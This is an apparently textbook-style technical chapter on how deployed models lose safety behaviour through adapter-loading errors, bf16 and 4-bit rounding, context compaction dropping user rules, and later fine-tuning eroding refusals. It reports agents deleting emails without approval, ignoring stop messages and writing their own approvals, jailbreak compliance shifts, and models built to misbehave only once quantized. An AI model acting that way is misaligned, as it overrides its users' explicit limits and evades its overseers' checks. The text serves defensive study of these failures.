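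Repeating 700 steps is usually manageable. It is worse if someone mistakes the checkpoint from step 4,000 for the finished model and deploys it. If the examples about protecting customers' details came after that step, the assistant would answer support questions well but would not have been trained to protect those details.

To continue as if nothing had happened, the program needs more than the weights:

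- The optimizer state, meaning the running averages and the step count. If these start again from zero, Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, although most of its steps are much smaller.
- The position in the data. Otherwise the program may begin again with the first batch, repeating some records and perhaps never reaching others.
- The state of the random-number generators, which set the order of the records. The original seed is not enough, because the generators have moved on since the start.

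Even then, different hardware can change the outcome. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) trained a robot-control model with the same seed once on each of two types of graphics card. One version succeeded at 52.2% of its tasks and the other at 48.2%, a gap about as large as a new seed produces. When Singh repeated six other runs on the same type of card, at least 498 of each model's 500 test attempts had the same result as before.

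### An adapter that the server does not load

If the company trains its safety update into an adapter, the server has to load the right base model, the adapter file and the adapter's settings. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, write the combined weights as

*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *r* is the adapter's rank and *α* is a number that sets its strength. A server that starts with only the base model still gives fluent replies, but without the update. The same happens if the program creates an adapter and fails to fill in the trained numbers. Training normally starts with *B* at zero, so an empty adapter adds nothing. A wrong setting can also weaken the update. With a rank of 16 and *α* at 32, the server should double *BA*, but if someone enters 16 for *α*, the update has half its intended strength.

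The adapter's matrices fit any model with the same dimensions, so a server may apply them to the wrong base model without raising an error. If training moved a weight from 0.80 to 0.83, the adapter stores only the 0.03 difference. On a newer base model where that weight is 0.70, the result is 0.73, a value that nobody trained or tested. The safety rule might still work, but the company would have to test it to find out.

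An engineer can run the same prompt with the adapter on and off and compare the token probabilities. If they are identical, the adapter is having no effect. If they differ, some weights have loaded, and the engineer can check that they are the right ones by comparing the adapter-on probabilities with those recorded at the end of training.

### Updates too small for the number format

Many training programs store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step tries to add 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02, the program rounds the result back to the old value because that is the closest one available. A thousand such updates should raise the weight to 0.03, but they leave it unchanged. In general, bf16 loses any update smaller than 1/512 of the weight.

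The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights at 32 bits. The program adds each update to the master copy, then rounds it to make a working copy for the calculations. In the example, the small updates add up in the master copy. After seven of them, the master copy is past the midpoint between two bf16 values, so the working copy rounds up to the higher one. For 7 billion parameters, the master copy takes 28 GB.

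Stochastic rounding needs no master copy. It rounds up or down at random, with a probability that depends on how close the result is to each of the two neighboring values. An update of 0.00001 is 8% of the 0.00012 gap, so the weight has an 8% chance of moving up by the whole gap, and on average it moves by the right amount. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) discusses this method and Kahan summation, which stores the part lost in rounding and adds it to the next update. In a pretraining experiment in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), bf16 weights with stochastic rounding performed close to 32-bit weights.

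Singh looked at 12 open codebases for fine-tuning robot-control models and found that nine had a default or documented recipe that trained bf16 weights without a master copy. Five of the nine trained adapters, and two of those five also trained the part of the model that outputs the robot's actions. The adapters' learning rates were high enough that full-sized updates were not lost to rounding. The other four trained whole weight matrices. One program accepted a setting for 32-bit weights but did not apply it, which Singh discovered only by running it.

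In Singh's runs without a master copy, at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights left the weights unchanged. Adding the copy raised one model's success rate from 89.0% to 97.7% at the default learning rate, and from 5.1% to 80.9% at a tenth of that rate. The loss fell during training with or without the copy, so it was not a clear sign of the problem. These were short runs on one set of tasks, and the models trained at the lower rate had not finished learning, so the gap at that rate may be unusually large.

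Unlearning often uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, where rounding discards the most updates. So does reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), a typical update was about 0.000001, but an update had to reach 0.000061 to change a weight of median size. After four steps, only 1.16% of the weights had changed in bf16, compared with 9.21% in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing.

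### When the saved model is not the one that people tested

Keeping a master copy can cause a different problem in reinforcement learning, where one program usually updates the 32-bit master while another generates answers with a bf16 copy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the copy's weights changed at each step, so the copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind. The master contained many small, untested changes that had never affected an answer.

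Some of these changes were harmful. At one point in a run on programming problems, the bf16 copy solved 59.8% of them and the master solved 9.1%. In five of nine runs, the gap reached at least 12 percentage points at some checkpoint, and in two of those it was that large at the final checkpoint. When Gao and Gao converted one saved master to bf16, it solved 58.5% of the problems, but the fp16 version of the same file solved 16.5%. An engineer who published the fp16 version, or resumed training from the master, could end up with a much worse model than the one that passed the tests.

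The two stayed within three points of each other in 12 runs that used stochastic rounding for the copy and calculated the training loss on that same copy. Both parts were necessary. In two tests with stochastic rounding alone, the model got stuck repeating itself or never finished its reasoning. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### Rounding a finished model

Developers often compress a finished model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Four bits allow 16 values. If these are spread evenly from −0.08 to 0.08, they are 0.0107 apart, and a weight of 0.020, which falls between 0.0160 and 0.0267, is rounded to 0.0160. If unlearning had raised the weight to 0.021, it would still be rounded to 0.0160, and the edit would be lost. Eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.0006 apart, so the edit would be kept.

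A few small edits do change the stored value, and by more than intended. The midpoint between the two values is 0.0213, so if unlearning raises a weight from 0.0210 to 0.0215, the stored value jumps from 0.0160 to 0.0267, about 20 times the intended change.

Mishra and Mehreen measured how much gradient ascent with a retain loss changed the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. The average change was 0.00003, and over 99.9% of the weights had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. They set one quantization range for the whole model or for each matrix. Many real formats set a range for each small group of weights, which makes the spacing between values finer. But even with the example's spacing of 0.0107, only about 0.3% of changes of 0.00003 would cross a midpoint between values.

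### Unlearned text that returns at 4 bits

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested whether forgetting survives this rounding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the two MUSE collections, BBC news and the Harry Potter books, and unlearned each with gradient ascent and with NPO. They ran each method either alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a KL retain loss, and then quantized the models. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the books matched the original text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

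| Model | Before quantization | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, KL retain loss | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, KL retain loss | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

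The score of the retrained model, the negative control, hardly changed, so quantization does not make a model reproduce books it was never trained on. Gradient ascent alone still worked after quantization only because it had ruined the model, which scored zero on the retained material too. AWQ and GPTQ, more elaborate 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave similar results on the news articles.

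Averaged over the methods with a retain loss, the models kept 21% of the forgotten knowledge before quantization and 83% after it. The second figure depends on whether the quantized models are compared with the quantized or the unquantized original. For gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, Zhang and colleagues give 89%, which matches the model's score of 75.6 divided by the quantized original's 85.3. Dividing by the unquantized original's 99.8 would give 76%. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13% to 54% on the news articles, which matches the earlier copying scores divided by the unquantized original's score. Dividing by the quantized original's score would change the 54% to 92%. The quantized original seems the better standard here because quantization alone had already made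 the model worse at reciting the articles.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of the forgotten knowledge to how small the edits are. Low learning rates and retain losses keep the unlearned weights so close to the originals that both round to nearly the same values. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, arguing that forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights and that rounding pushes the model out of it.

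Size alone probably does not explain everything. If 10,000 weights scattered between the 4-bit values each rise by 0.00003, about 28 of them will jump by 0.0107, which adds up to the same total. Rounding therefore scatters the edit over a few weights as much as it deletes it, and the result depends on how well the forgetting tolerates that. (The bf16 updates had no such chance, because each training step started exactly on a stored value.)

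Quantization does not always bring back forgotten text. Abitante and colleagues tested the same six methods on the same collections, and 4-bit quantization never raised the copying score by more than half a point. In many cases the models had hardly forgotten anything, so there was little to recover. But gradient ascent with a KL retain loss had cut copying of the books from 99.7 to zero while preserving most of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, and copying stayed at zero after quantization. The researchers had searched widely for the best weight on the retain loss, which may explain the difference. Quantization alone also recovered little in Hu and colleagues' test on invented personal records.

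To make the edits larger, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the model with the strongest forget gradients. With gradient ascent and a KL retain loss, this cut the 4-bit copying score for the books from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score on retained material from 51.3 to 35.5. Wang and colleagues simulated rounding during unlearning. With the same losses, their method lowered the copying score for the news articles from 33.8 to 22.2, compared with 18.5 for a quantized retrained model. Mishra and Mehreen's method, which pushes the model's outputs away from the original's, hardly helped. Its best 4-bit copying score was 24.2, compared with 24.4 without it, and most settings were worse.

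Unlearning survived quantization better with two other methods. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's internal activations, reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits on MUSE or the weapons questions. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the 4-bit copying score was 5.8 for the news articles and 0.9 for the books. A quantized retrained model scored much higher, about 20 and 14, so the method may be suppressing the text more than the definition of unlearning requires.

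### Refusals after quantization

Research has found that compression has mixed effects on safety behavior. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study in which quantized models became unsafe although they still predicted text well. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen refusals and that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness.

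Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found effects in both directions across three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One test began each reply to a harmful request with eight tokens of a compliant answer. An automatic judge rated Qwen2.5-3B's continuations as harmful in 18.0% of cases before 4-bit quantization and 24.2% after it. Kaya's own labels showed a larger increase of 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33 points. The other two models showed no significant change.

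In the other test, the models received jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, and wrote their replies from the first word. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreaks before quantization and 34.8% after. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

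Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors among nearby weights, or replacing them with random noise, changed the rates by close to zero on average. Reversing the sign of every error moved the estimates in the opposite direction. The shifts therefore came from the particular errors in each file. Even half the real error lowered Llama's rate of complying with jailbreaks by 5.8 points, while its predictions of ordinary text barely changed, so a standard quality check could miss the shift.

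This may explain why earlier audits disagreed, since each tested different files. The number of bits per weight is a poor predictor of whether a model will shift. The popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M did not shift Qwen2.5-3B or Llama, but another format with the same number of bits per weight did shift Qwen. In a 2026 audit by Kadadekar, which Kaya summarizes, some quantized models' refusal rates changed by up to 57 points, but no Q4_K_M version changed by more than three. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests.

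An attacker can also exploit the rounding. Kaya cites work in which researchers built models that behave well at full precision but badly once quantized. A developer who tested only the full-precision version would approve such a model. Developers can also use quantization to repair a model. *Q-realign* (2026) adds a safety correction to this step and reports restoring a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model within 40 minutes on one graphics card.

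### What to test on the file that customers use

Xu and colleagues warn against treating results from one checkpoint as proof of removal throughout a deployed system. If the support company serves a 4-bit model, its full-precision checkpoint is not even the model that customers talk to. The company should run its release tests on the exact files the server loads, after any merging and quantization:

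1. Compare the hashes of the base model, the adapter and the settings with the recorded ones, and confirm that the adapter changes the output.
2. Ask about something that only the last part of the training taught, to catch an early checkpoint.
3. Try to recover the address from the 4-bit model and from a 4-bit copy of a model fine-tuned without it. An unquantized reference would mix the effects of unlearning and quantization.
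4. Send several hundred identical prompts to the full-precision and quantized models, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, replies with a compliant start, and harmless requests that look suspicious.

For the last test, the company should count the prompts on which only one of the two models complied. In Kaya's jailbreak test with Llama, only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit model complied on 13. A few changed answers prove little. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts in the compliant-start test, but the changes nearly canceled out.

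Changing the conversion program, number of bits or group size changes the rounding errors, so the company has to repeat the tests each time. If it publishes the weights, other people will make their own 4-bit copies, some in formats the company has never tried.

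## Safety instructions lost when a conversation is summarized

The supervisor's rule against emailing anyone outside the company exists only in the context window, and the assistant can lose it before the conversation ends. When the conversation gets too long for the window, the software replaces the earlier part with a short summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out the rule, the assistant keeps working without it.

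### How compaction works

Suppose the supervisor types the rule in the morning and then asks the assistant to work through 200 delivery complaints. Every complaint, search result and reply adds text to the history, *H*.

1. **Trigger.** The software counts the tokens in *H* and starts compaction when length(*H*) ≥ *αL*, where *L* is the size of the context window and *α* is a fraction set in advance. With a window of 128,000 tokens and *α* at 0.8, this happens at 102,400 tokens.
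2. **Summary.** The software sends *H* to a model, often the one doing the work, and asks for a summary, *C*(*H*).
3. **Replacement.** The software puts *C*(*H*) in place of *H*. The model writes all its later replies from the summary and whatever messages follow it.

The point at which summarization starts varies between products. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 90% to 95% of the context window for most coding agents. Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation gives a default of 150,000 tokens for one version of the feature.

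Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summarizing 100,000-token histories shortened them by a factor of 182 on average. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were about the same length, so the summary of a longer session has less room for each detail.

In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for a summary that lets the model continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention rules. The support assistant's summary might therefore list 140 of the 200 complaints as settled and give the next step as asking the courier for photos of a damaged router. This describes the work well, but the courier is outside the company. If the summary would have been the same without the supervisor's rule, the rule can't affect what the model does next.

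Nobody gets an error message, and the work continues as before. The supervisor could check the summary for the rule, but some products don't allow this. OpenAI's documentation describes its compacted text as opaque and not meant for people to interpret.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described such a loss on February 23, 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email, to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts quoted by Willison (2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer it was running on and shut the agent down there. Ahmed (2026), in *The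 world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files beforehand, but didn't know whether one remained. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored Yue's messages telling it to stop, since she sent them during the deletions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". The messages in Yue's screenshot all contained other words.

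Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Yue's question repeated the rule, so the model could have given that answer whether or not the rule had survived in the summary, and finding out would require reading the summary itself.

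### Repeating the inbox task

Wang and colleagues set up a similar task to see how often this happens. They filled an inbox with 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens, and asked an agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and could delete emails without further checks. When the history reached 100,000 tokens, the software summarized it with the same prompt OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

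| | Sessions with unauthorized deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions came from 20 runs, each continued five times with a different phrase, such as "Keep going." There were only 20 separate summaries, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 100 independent sessions.

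Only 25 of the 100 sessions used a summary that kept the rule, although the prompt had a section for constraints and preferences. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%).

Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of failures, but 13 remained. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summary may have contributed to these failures. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the summary had changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional mail and spam, and a restated rule would have to override that task.

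### How often a summary keeps the rule

The same study introduces ConPACT, a larger set of tests. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and added each one to the start of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. After compaction, a language model judged whether the summary still contained the rule. The model's judgments matched a human's on all 50 examples the human checked.

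On average, 17% of the rules survived. That figure covers very different results:

| Method of compaction | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
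| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Open-weight models that wrote summaries kept 9% of the rules on average. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories but in fewer trials, kept 50%. The other two methods, which cut text without summarizing it, kept almost none and lowered the overall average to 17%. A company can't infer much about its own assistant from that average, because even with the same model and prompt, the share of rules kept ranged from 98.0% to 6.7% depending on the setting.

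The chat histories were also rather artificial. Each one joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so the rule sat at the top of a session that had no single task. Most methods did somewhat better with rules that people had actually written, but none kept more than 28.6% of them. Wang and colleagues took 126 such rules from GitHub issues, which are requests that programmers post about a project, along with the sessions in which coding agents had worked on those issues. Some agents had repeated the rule, which gave the summarizer another chance to include it.

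A user can make a rule a little more likely to survive compaction. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt in the tool-use setting, 36% of rules survived when they were at the start of the history, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Calling the rule important helped, as did repeating it, though the benefit of repetition leveled off at around 30 repetitions. Compacting earlier also helped. In the tool-use setting, about 90% of rules survived when the history was only 10,000 tokens long, but a session would have to be compacted many more times at that length.

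To find out how much the loss affects behavior, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a request that tempted it to break the rule. In one version the model was free to write a reply or call a tool:

| What the model could read | Replies that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, without the rule | 27.8% |
| Full history, with the rule | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 31.8% |
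| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model followed the rule hardly more often than if it had never been given it. But even with the full history available, it broke the rule in about a quarter of cases, presumably because the rule was some 100,000 tokens back. Avoiding compaction would therefore not have been enough. The model followed the rule most reliably when it read a short summary with the rule immediately after the summary.

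### Company rules and trained norms

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether some kinds of rule are more vulnerable than others. The study covered seven models and 1,323 episodes, 189 of them with ordinary compaction. In each episode, the model received a rule, did some routine work, and then got a request that would break the rule. One rule was the same as the supervisor's, and the request was to email a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the model's tool call for the forbidden action but never executed the call.

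With the full history in view, no model ever broke a rule. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of episodes. The differences between models were large:

| Model | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% |

Each of these figures comes from 27 episodes. Chen points out that DeepSeek broke the rules more often after compaction (59%) than when it had never received them (37%). The difference is six episodes, which could easily be chance.

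A language model judged whether the summary still contained the rule. There were no violations in the 90 episodes where it did, compared with violations in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Those totals include episodes in which Chen had deliberately tried to get the rule dropped. In a separate check of 81 episodes, three models voted on whether the rule had survived, and the corresponding violation rates were 0% and 40%.

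Two further tests support the idea that models break rules because the summary leaves them out. GLM-5.1 broke no rules with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and restoring the rule to that summary brought the rate back to zero. Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53% of episodes when it used DeepSeek's summaries, while DeepSeek broke them in 13% when it used GLM's. GLM's perfect score in the main test therefore reflects good summaries more than careful action.

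Compaction increased violations of company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on outside email, by 50 percentage points. It increased violations of general safety norms, which the models had learned in training, by only six points, and none of the models disclosed a customer's social security number or switched off audit logging. A model's learned refusals remain in its weights when an instruction disappears, but its training doesn't cover a particular company's ban on outside email. A company that tests its assistant only on obviously dangerous requests could therefore conclude that compaction is harmless.

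The effect also depended on where the rule appeared. In a test with three models and the five company rules, violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the software did not compact. UK AISI's *Compaction*, the documentation for a tool that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models, states that this tool also keeps system messages in place when a summary replaces the conversation.

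Chen set a tight word limit on the summaries, which probably made the headline figure worse. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A real assistant might be allowed a longer summary, but it would also have to summarize far more text than Chen's short sessions contained. It might also compact the conversation several times, and in Chen's test the violation rate reached 78% after four compactions.

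### Good scores, missing rules

Developers who test compaction only by whether an agent still finishes its work may not notice that safety instructions have been lost. Salle and colleagues ran coding agents on tasks that took up to ten hours, and varied the number of tokens that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, although GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. But the score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one of the three benchmarks.

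In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. Its instructions contain three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist. By the tenth summary, about two were missing. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a rule that is left out once rarely returns.

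Part of that increase may come from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often, so it probably produced many of the late summaries. It also left out the most rules, an average of 2.73 of the three, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The scores hold up after a compaction because the agent's work is on disk, and it can open its files to see what it has built. But none of those files contains the rule against using the internet. Salle and colleagues did not find that losing the rules made the agents cheat. In their runs, cheating began before the first compaction, and an agent that is already cheating may be less likely to repeat the rules in its summary.

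They also looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, where the summaries kept 81% of 269 instructions. That is far above ConPACT's 17%, probably because the models were stronger and because over a third of the instructions described what to build, which a summary of the work would naturally include. The summaries lost only 6% of those instructions, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, a category that would include "Don't email anyone outside the company."

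### Keeping the rule out of the summary

Asking for a better summary helps, but models can still lose most of the user's rules. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting rule from the user. In the chat setting, this raised the share of rules kept by gpt-oss-120b from 1.3% to 24.8%, and by Qwen3-30B from 3.3% to 37.6%.

Storing the rules separately worked much better. A small model with 9 billion parameters reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list, which the software attaches to the end of the summary after compaction. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the setting, and the share of correct choices in a two-option test rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The model missed 12% of rules about actions, its highest miss rate, and these are the rules that would stop an email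 or a deletion. Because it reads only what the user types, it would also miss a policy that the assistant found in a company document. It also never removes rules, so a rule that the supervisor later withdraws could remain on the list.

Chen's version, called pinning, copies the rule into a protected store, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. This brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. The models did not become overcautious, completing 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full conversation. Pinning only works if someone has stated the rule clearly enough to quote.

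These results look better than the 13 failures in 100 when Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the inbox task. One reason may be that Chen's models had to make only one decision, with the rule close by. The inbox agent could work for hundreds of turns after a single reminder, and it could delete something on any of them.

The supervisor could also put the rule in a file. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, recommends this because the program's instruction and memory files survive compaction, while rules typed into the chat may not. Yue's agent wrote the rule it had broken into such a file after the incident. But Chen's result for memory entries shows that the method of loading matters. If the software reads the file only at the start of the session, the text becomes part of the history and can be lost, so the software has to reread the file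 after each compaction to protect the rule.

All these methods keep the rule where the model can read it, but the model may still break it. The VelvetShark guide makes the same point and advises users to restrict the tools as well. An email tool set to reject outside addresses would do so whatever the summary contained, and a delete tool that required the user's approval would have prevented all 30 of the inbox failures. But some rules can't be turned into settings. An instruction to check with a supervisor whenever a customer seems distressed depends on the model's judgment, so the model has to be able to read it.

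## How later training weakens safety fine-tuning

A refusal that a model learned in training survives compaction because it is stored in the weights. But the support company will train those weights again when next year's records come in, and this can weaken refusals even if none of the records concern safety.

### Why new training overwrites old training

When a model loses an earlier skill while training on a new one, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Each training step lowers the loss only on the examples in the current batch. Suppose the loss on refusals is (*w* − 0.6)², which is lowest when the weight *w* is 0.6, and the loss on support replies is (*w* − 0.2)², which is lowest at 0.2. If safety fine-tuning leaves the weight at 0.6 and the company then trains on support records alone, the weight moves to 0.2 and the refusal loss rises from 0 to 0.16. If half the examples were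 refusals, the weight would settle at 0.4 and both losses would be 0.04. Training on support records alone wouldn't change a weight that doesn't affect the loss on those records.

A model forgets an old task when training on a new task changes weights that both use and nothing in the new data preserves the old one. Unlearning methods add a retain loss to prevent this. Fine-tuning erodes edited facts in much the same way.

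Training on records about routers and refunds may make a model readier to help with any request, including fraud, because in nearly every record someone asks for something and gets it. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, attribute the loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting. They found that methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced the loss across three tasks and three model families. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show why refusals often fade faster than other skills.

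### The discovery in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the effect widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. Fine-tuning for one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of replies with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively.

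Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals on other topics, so a test that covered only a few topics could have missed most of the change.

### Measurements on newer models

Researchers have since measured the effect on newer models, with mixed results. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on as few as 100 Alpaca examples. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained adapters on three harmless tasks (writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions) one after another, in all six possible orders. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with a version that other developers had trained further to reason. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should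 be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters until they did well on tasks with checkable answers.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply. The studies used different prompts and judges, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Later training | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
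| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 Alpaca examples, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, adapter | 6.2% | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | Guo and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | Three tasks, average of six orders | 52.1% | 68.7% | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
| Llama 3 8B | Three tasks, average of six orders | 5.8% | 33.5% | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
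| Gemma 2 9B | Three tasks, average of six orders | 2.1% | 8.5% | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Reasoning training (VibeThinker-3B) | 10.5% | 15.4% | Latif and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | School mathematics, adapter | 9.4% | 11.2% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Science questions, adapter | 5.1% | 3.6% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B | School mathematics, adapter | 27.0% | 8.5% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |

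Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also counted refusals directly, on 60 harmful prompts and three of the six orders. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97% to 64% and Mistral's from 72% to 15%. Some of the lost refusals were unnecessary, though. Before the training, Llama also refused 72.4% of harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, compared with 12.3% afterwards.

The order of the tasks made a large difference. When Llama learned to answer science questions first, its rate of harmful replies after that step was 10.4%. When that task came last, the rate averaged 47.7%. A company therefore can't test each planned update separately on the original model and assume that the results will hold when it applies the updates one after another.

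The jump to 75.4% is probably due in part to rough training. The same 100 examples lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples, it fell to 28.0%, close to the score expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues describe the damage to general ability as mild, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Qwen2.5 is better evidence for their claim, since its MMLU score fell by less than five points while its rate of harmful replies rose by 56 points.

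A developer's own later training stages can also weaken safety. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, published checkpoints from each stage. Latif and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning reduced unsafe answers on one benchmark from 35.4% to 4.8%, but the rate rose to 9.8% in the finished chat model. In the version trained to reason, the rate rose from 13.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 15.3% at the end of training. The two versions had different training data and goals, so the gap between them can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

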